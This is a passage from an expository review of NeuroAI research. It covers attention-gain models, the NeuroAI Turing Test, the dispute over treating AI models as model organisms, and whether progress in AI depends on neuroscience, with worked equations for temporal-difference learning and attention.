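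Lindsay and Miller then checked whether changes of a realistic size would be enough. Activity in the model had to change by about 5% to reproduce the average effect of a cue in several detection experiments. In monkeys, attention to a neuron's preferred direction of motion had raised responses in MT, a motion-processing area, by about 7%. For another monkey experiment, the model needed a change of roughly 12%, but firing rates in V4 had risen by only 3.6%. Lindsay and Miller suggest that other areas, or changes in how neurons' activity is correlated, may also contribute.

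Lindsay and Miller also tested a rival mechanism, which set the gain using gradient values instead of tuning values. It improved performance as much as the tuning-based method when applied at the final layers, and more when applied at the middle ones. Gradient-based changes at an early layer also produced the tuning-based pattern by the final layer. A neuroscientist recording from a late visual area could therefore find the pattern that the tuning theory predicts even if attention followed a different rule in an earlier area.

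To distinguish between the theories, they propose recording the same neurons during two tasks with the same cue. In one task, the animal reports whether a striped pattern at a particular angle is present. In the other, it reports the colour of the pattern at that angle. The tuning theory predicts the same neural changes in both tasks, and the gradient theory predicts different ones.

In the 2023 paper, Lindsay writes that a mechanism proved in a network gives only indirect support for its role in the brain, so neuroscientists still need to manipulate real circuits. In one project she reviews, researchers trained thousands of artificial agents to manipulate an object and identified units that represented the value of a situation or the choice of action. They silenced these units, a method called ablation, and found that the agents' performance depended on them. They then verified the role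 of these representations by recording and perturbing neural activity in mice.

### Using other brains as the standard

Defenders of scoring can answer part of this criticism by defining success more clearly. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. Their test extends the original Turing test, which measures whether a machine's behaviour can pass for a person's, to include internal activity.

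A recent simulation shows why behaviour alone is not enough to validate a model. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes how Tuthill, Bingni Brunton and two other researchers connected a wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body. They trained an artificial network to convert the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very realistically, but the researchers call the result biologically meaningless.

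In the NeuroAI Turing Test, researchers choose a measure of distance and calculate it between every pair of animals and between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

By this standard, models have little room left to improve on some familiar benchmarks. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the agreement between individuals on commonly used recordings from macaque IT, and on human brain scans taken during natural viewing. Another monkey's brain may therefore be no better at predicting the variance that a model leaves unexplained. Large gaps remain elsewhere, including in a frontal area of the primate brain and in scans of people listening to sounds. Feather and colleagues want new benchmarks rather than small gains on old ones.

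Feather and colleagues also use the standard to answer a criticism that Jeffrey Bowers and a co-author made in 2024, that models match IT largely because of how they process image backgrounds. They reply that IT itself represents more than an object's category, so a good model of IT should too. Comparisons between animals show how much of this information a model should contain.

The test can miss real differences when there are few animals, as in many monkey experiments. If the distance measure is symmetric, three animals give three distances between animals and three between the model and an animal. Even if all three of the model's distances are larger than every distance between animals, a two-sided rank-sum test, one of the suggested tests, gives p = 0.1, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The decision then depends entirely on the second condition, which compares the sizes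 of the distances.

Whether a model passes also depends on the measure. Feather and colleagues allow any measure, including controlled behavioural experiments, and recommend the strictest one that suits the scientific question. But a model that computes in the same way as the brain could fail if the measure is as sensitive to activation functions as SVCCA was, and one that works differently could pass if the measure ignores what units contribute to behaviour. Like Lindsay, Feather and colleagues want to capture similarity at the algorithmic level, but their standard compares activity between systems, while hers requires a researcher to change something and predict the result.

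### The dispute over "model organisms"

Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, criticises brain scores more directly and describes a misleading match that an intervention exposed. Language models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex because words with more letters usually contain more speech sounds. The models' activity reflects the number of letters and the cortex responds to the sounds, so one predicts the other. When Toneva's team disrupted a model's information about word length, it could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. The team noticed the problem because neuroscientists already understand this region fairly well, and the team might have missed it in a less familiar region.

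Toneva argues that researchers should treat such models as "model organisms". Nobody built a language model, a mouse or a fruit fly to test a theory of the brain, so researchers must first discover how each one works. If the model fits the brain poorly, they can train it further on recordings of people listening to stories or watching films, which Toneva calls brain-tuning. Tuned models predict brain activity better for new people and new stories, and word length alone does not explain the improvement. But because this match comes partly from training on brain data, it cannot support the model as Lindsay's undesigned matches do, so interventions become more important.

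According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several other teams are spending tens of millions of dollars to train models on brain data, and Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or began building such models this year. In *The Journal of Neuroscience*, Brunton and Patrick Mineault debate whether models that predict brain activity will also explain it, and whether an explanation requires a model of the body.

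In *Reserve the term 'model organism' for biological systems*, Coutanche (2026) accepts that artificial networks are powerful tools for studying vision and language, but objects to calling them model organisms. He cites a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications* that described deep networks as "different model organisms", which he thinks puts them alongside mice, fruit flies and monkeys. Biology has no single definition that could settle the matter, since definitions vary even over which organisms count, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026).

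Toneva's word-length experiment would be just as informative under another name. Coutanche's point about shared evolutionary history matters more when researchers use a finding in a network to draw conclusions about people. Lindsay's 2022 proposal does not depend on drawing such conclusions, because it requires only that the same analysis tools apply to networks and brains.

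## Whether progress in AI needs neuroscience

Saying that AI needs neuroscience can mean that neuroscience helped AI in the past, that it could help now, or that AI cannot advance without it. Lindsay wrote in her 2020 review of convolutional networks that it had helped in the past. In a review of attention that year, she aimed to help AI researchers take further inspiration from biology "where fruitful", so she thought neuroscience could still help. As far as those reviews and her later reported remarks show, she has not taken a position on whether AI could advance without it.

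The published notes to her interviews contain no answer either. The notes for Brain Inspired's *BI 108 Grace Lindsay* (2021) list the birth of AI among the topics, and in *On models of the mind* (2023), Einevoll and Lindsay discussed how mathematical models have shaped explanations of the brain. The host, not Lindsay, wrote on the page for Science for Progress' *53 A Neuroscientist's View on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that artificial networks "still are far behind what a brain can do".

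### From cat neurons to AlexNet

In the mid-twentieth century, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of cats and described two main kinds. A simple cell responds to a bar of light or dark at one place and one angle. A complex cell also responds best to one angle, but it responds just as strongly if the bar moves to a nearby place. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that each complex cell probably receives signals from several simple cells that respond best to the same angle at slightly different places.

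In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima turned these findings into a working program, the Neocognitron. Its S-cells, named after simple cells, applied the same grid of weights at every location in the image. Its C-cells, named after complex cells, each combined several S-cells with the same preference but different locations. Fukushima repeated this pair of layers several times, extending a description of V1 into a model of the whole ventral stream. In his abstract, which the lecture slides of STATS 385 (2017) reproduce, he compares the network's structure with Hubel and Wiesel's model of the visual system.

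The Neocognitron adjusted its weights through repeated exposure to unlabelled images. Modern CNNs keep its layout but learn from labelled images by backpropagation, the method used to train the digit-reading network of 1989 and AlexNet in 2012. Lindsay concludes from AlexNet's success that the features neuroscientists had found in the visual system could support vision, and that "they simply needed appropriate learning algorithms and data."

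By that conclusion, neuroscience contributed the network's layout, but not the training method and data that made it work. According to Quanta Magazine, backpropagation was not directly based on neuroscience, and AlexNet's million labelled photographs are unlike anything an animal learns from. Lindsay adds that computer scientists have since varied CNN designs mainly to raise benchmark scores, and that correspondence with biology is "not a driving factor" for them.

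### How much the engineers borrowed

The psychologist Samuel Gershman cites Lindsay's review in his own account of this history, *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024), but he thinks the usual version gives biology too much credit. He notes that the simple cells Hubel and Wiesel reported in 1959 varied a great deal. Some had symmetrical receptive fields and others lopsided ones, and the fields ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, a wide spread given that the sharp centre of vision covers about 1 degree. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel also reported that receptive fields grow larger away from that centre. In the Neocognitron and nearly all later CNNs, by contrast, the cells in a layer are shifted copies of one another.

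This departure from the data turned out to be very useful. A program that applies a three-by-three filter at 10,000 locations has to learn 9 weights if the locations share them and 90,000 if they don't. Lindsay would like modelers to replace weight sharing with something more biological, while Gershman sees it as an example of engineers gaining by ignoring biology.

His other main example is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Its central method, temporal-difference learning, corrects a prediction of future reward by an error:

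δ = r + γV′ − V

Here V is the old prediction, r is the reward that arrives, V′ is the new prediction and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. If a program predicted 5, receives 1 and now predicts 6, with γ at 0.9, the error is 1.4 and the program raises its old prediction. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed the approach, wrote about animal conditioning in 1981 and again in 1990, using largely the same experiments, but only the later work used the temporal-difference method. Gershman argues that if the animal data had been a powerful source of inspiration, the method should already have appeared in 1981. In the years between, researchers had worked out the structure of the engineering problem. The evidence linking the method to dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, came later still. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical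 AI and Human Cognition* similarly argues that biology helped researchers identify useful ideas in each of these cases but did not supply a complete method.

More generally, Gershman doubts that anyone can infer a computational principle directly from recordings of neurons, because researchers have to know what kind of structure they are looking for. Neuroscientists took information theory and Fourier analysis from other fields to interpret the brain. He therefore recommends looking for convergence. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists later find signs of it in the brain, that suggests the algorithm is on the right track.

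Gershman's history shows that the biological data were not sufficient. It is weaker as evidence that they made no difference, since Sutton and Barto were trying to explain animal learning as well as build machines, and nobody can know what they would have built without that interest. Gershman accepts that studies of the visual system "undoubtedly" inspired CNNs, so he and Lindsay disagree mostly about how much the inspiration contributed. This contribution is hard to measure partly because people trace it differently. Lindsay connects the pooling step in CNNs with complex cells, while The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* connects it with lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours.

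### Two mechanisms called attention

Attention seems to be another idea AI borrowed from neuroscience, and the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, depends on it. In *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, Lindsay (2020) defines attention as "the flexible control of limited computational resources". She found that some forms of attention in machine learning fit this definition much better than the transformer's does.

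An early version helped networks translate sentences. One part of the network, the encoder, turns each input word into a list of numbers, vᵢ. Another part, the decoder, produces the translation one word at a time. At step t, the attention mechanism gives each input word a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to blend the words:

sₜᵢ = φ(hₜ₋₁, vᵢ)

αₜᵢ = exp(sₜᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sₜⱼ)

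cₜ = Σⱼ αₜⱼvⱼ

Here φ is a small trained network, hₜ₋₁ is the decoder's state after the previous word, and cₜ is the blend that the decoder uses to choose the next word. Suppose a network is translating "the black cat" into French and has produced "le". If the scores for the three English words are 0, 1 and 3, the weights are about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. "Cat" makes up most of the blend, so the network can produce "chat" before "noir" even though English has the opposite order.

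Lindsay considers this flexible and dependent on context, like attention in animals. The resemblance is even closer in vision, where some networks process one small patch of an image at a time and choose where to sample next, much as people move their eyes. Others multiply the activity of all units at a chosen location, which resembles what happens in the visual system when an animal attends to a place without looking at it.

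The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, processes the words of a sentence in parallel. From each word it computes three lists of numbers, called the query (q), key (k) and value (v), and combines them in a step called self-attention:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

To score words i and j, the program multiplies each entry in i's query by the matching entry in j's key, adds the products, and divides the sum by the square root of d, the number of entries in each. It then turns the scores into weights αᵢⱼ as before, and zᵢ is the new representation of word i.

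The important difference is that the scores in the translation network depend on h, the state of the part producing the output, so the task controls the selection, whereas in self-attention both q and k come from the words being encoded. In "the bank of the river", for instance, "river" can change the representation of "bank" before the network produces any output. Lindsay writes that self-attention has no obvious top-down component and serves more to create a good encoding than to select under limited resources. It also reduces the role of recurrence, which the brain relies on to process sequences. She suggests that the nearest equivalent in psychology may be priming, as when people recognise "doctor" faster after "hospital" than after "school". The original transformer kept the older, task-driven kind of attention in its decoder.

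The Transmitter's essay adds the objection that self-attention would be awkward for neurons, because it multiplies one set of activities by another, whereas most steps in a neural network multiply activity by stored weights. Andrew Lampinen, a cognitive psychologist at Google DeepMind, says that researchers have related transformers to earlier models of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and improved on those models. But engineers had already built the transformer, so this resemblance is convergence in Gershman's sense and not an idea taken from neuroscience.

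Lindsay accepts that psychology inspired machine attention, at least in spirit. But she observes that engineers want networks that are easy to train and perform well, so even large advances in machine learning need not make networks more like brains. She wrote this in April 2020, and the success of language models since then supports that observation.

### Neuroscience as the main beneficiary

According to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?*, Lindsay argued at a New York University workshop on AI in March 2023 that neuroscience, AI and the other disciplines that study neural systems now have such similar goals and methods that they could merge into one field, "neural systems understanding". She thought neuroscience would benefit most. It has existed for more than a century and still lacks a general theory of the brain. She had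 expected that people who developed artificial neural systems could come to neuroscientists for help, but in her opinion neuroscience "is not delivering".

This criticism applies to what neuroscience offers now. It does not imply that a better theory of the brain would be useless to engineers, and Lindsay did not say so.

An experiment by the psychologist Katharina Dobs shows what neuroscience can gain from deep networks. Her team trained a network with more than 100 million adjustable parameters to identify 450 types of object and name 1,700 celebrities from their faces. Disabling some units impaired only face recognition, and disabling others impaired only object recognition, so the network had developed separate parts for the two tasks without anyone designing them. The team then trained a network to categorise food. They expected no separation, because there was no evidence that the visual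 cortex had a specialised area for food, but they found one. Other teams have since discovered areas in the human brain that specialise in food. The network result came before the finding about the brain, which makes it stronger evidence than an explanation devised afterwards.

Others also expect ideas to flow mainly from AI to neuroscience. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, recommends that neuroscientists check whether principles behind generative AI also operate in the brain. Teams now training large models on brain recordings are borrowing the method that produced language models. A caption in The Transmitter's interview with the neuroscientist David Sussillo, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and neuroscience may help AI in the long term.

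### The case for dependence

Sussillo also co-wrote the best-known argument that AI needs more from neuroscience, *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022). It states that AI would "quite likely" need new inspiration from naturally intelligent systems. Lindsay is not one of its 27 authors.

Zador and colleagues based their argument on evolution. Animals have been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is recent and depends on those older abilities. AI in 2022 could beat anyone at chess, but no robot could walk to a shelf, take down the chess set and put out the pieces. They therefore proposed an "embodied Turing test", which compares how machines and animals interact with the physical world. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. They also named principles that engineers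 could copy, such as letting low-level parts of a control system act partly on their own, and turning movements that at first need slow planning into fast reflexes.

They also argued from efficiency. Training the language model GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to power a brain, which runs on about 20 watts, for about 5,700 years. Leo Kozachkov questioned such comparisons in Quanta Magazine because it is unclear whether a brain's training should include the evolution that shaped it. The same uncertainty affects comparisons of how much data brains and models need. Zador discussed on Brain Inspired (2024) how development and evolution might inspire AI that learns from less data. But Eghbal Hosseini, then a doctoral student at MIT, found that language models become proficient after about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of ten. That is far below the trillions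 Tal Linzen cited, which suggests that some of the gap reflects how developers choose to train their models.

Terrence Sejnowski, one of the 2022 authors, also co-wrote *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026). The paper concedes that language models have reached human or superhuman performance on diverse language tasks, but still hypothesises that general intelligence requires a body, because the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have one. Those examples are also all made of living cells, though, so the same reasoning would make cells necessary. Even if a body is necessary, neuroscience may not be, because engineers can put a network in a robot and train it without using research on brains.

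### What would count as evidence

Zador and colleagues base much of their case on physical skill. If a general-purpose model with no part copied from an animal's motor system learned to control a robot well, that would weaken the expectation that physical skill requires new discoveries about brains.

Success on a production line would not be enough to pass the embodied Turing test, because a production line is far more predictable than the woods where a beaver builds its dam. A high score also wouldn't show which ideas went into the model, so it couldn't be used to judge how much neuroscience contributed.

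If progress in AI required neuroscience, every advance would have to draw on it, and a single clear exception would refute the claim. Usefulness is a matter of probability:

P(advance | neuroscience) > P(advance | no neuroscience)

An advance made without neuroscience does not contradict this inequality, just as a patient's recovery without a drug does not prove that the drug is useless. Gershman writes that biology is not necessary for progress in AI, but that engineers can take useful ideas from it, such as chips that save energy by communicating in brief spikes as neurons do.

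The transformer is the best candidate for an exception. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, observes that many modern advances have no clear parallel in biological computing. But a transformer still stores what it has learned in the strengths of connections between simple units. The Transmitter's essay calls this idea a foundational tenet of neuroscience, even though it argues that progress in AI does not depend on the field. The transformer therefore shows that AI could make a major advance without new neuroscience, but not that AI could have started without earlier neuroscience.

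It is easier to test whether neuroscience is useful now, because researchers can train the same network with and without a biological feature. Srikanth Ramaswamy's team at Newcastle University did this in preliminary work in 2024 and found that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates. Engineers also have to account for the computing power and energy a feature requires. Ramaswamy warns that too much biological detail uses up both, and a developer could use them for a larger ordinary network instead.
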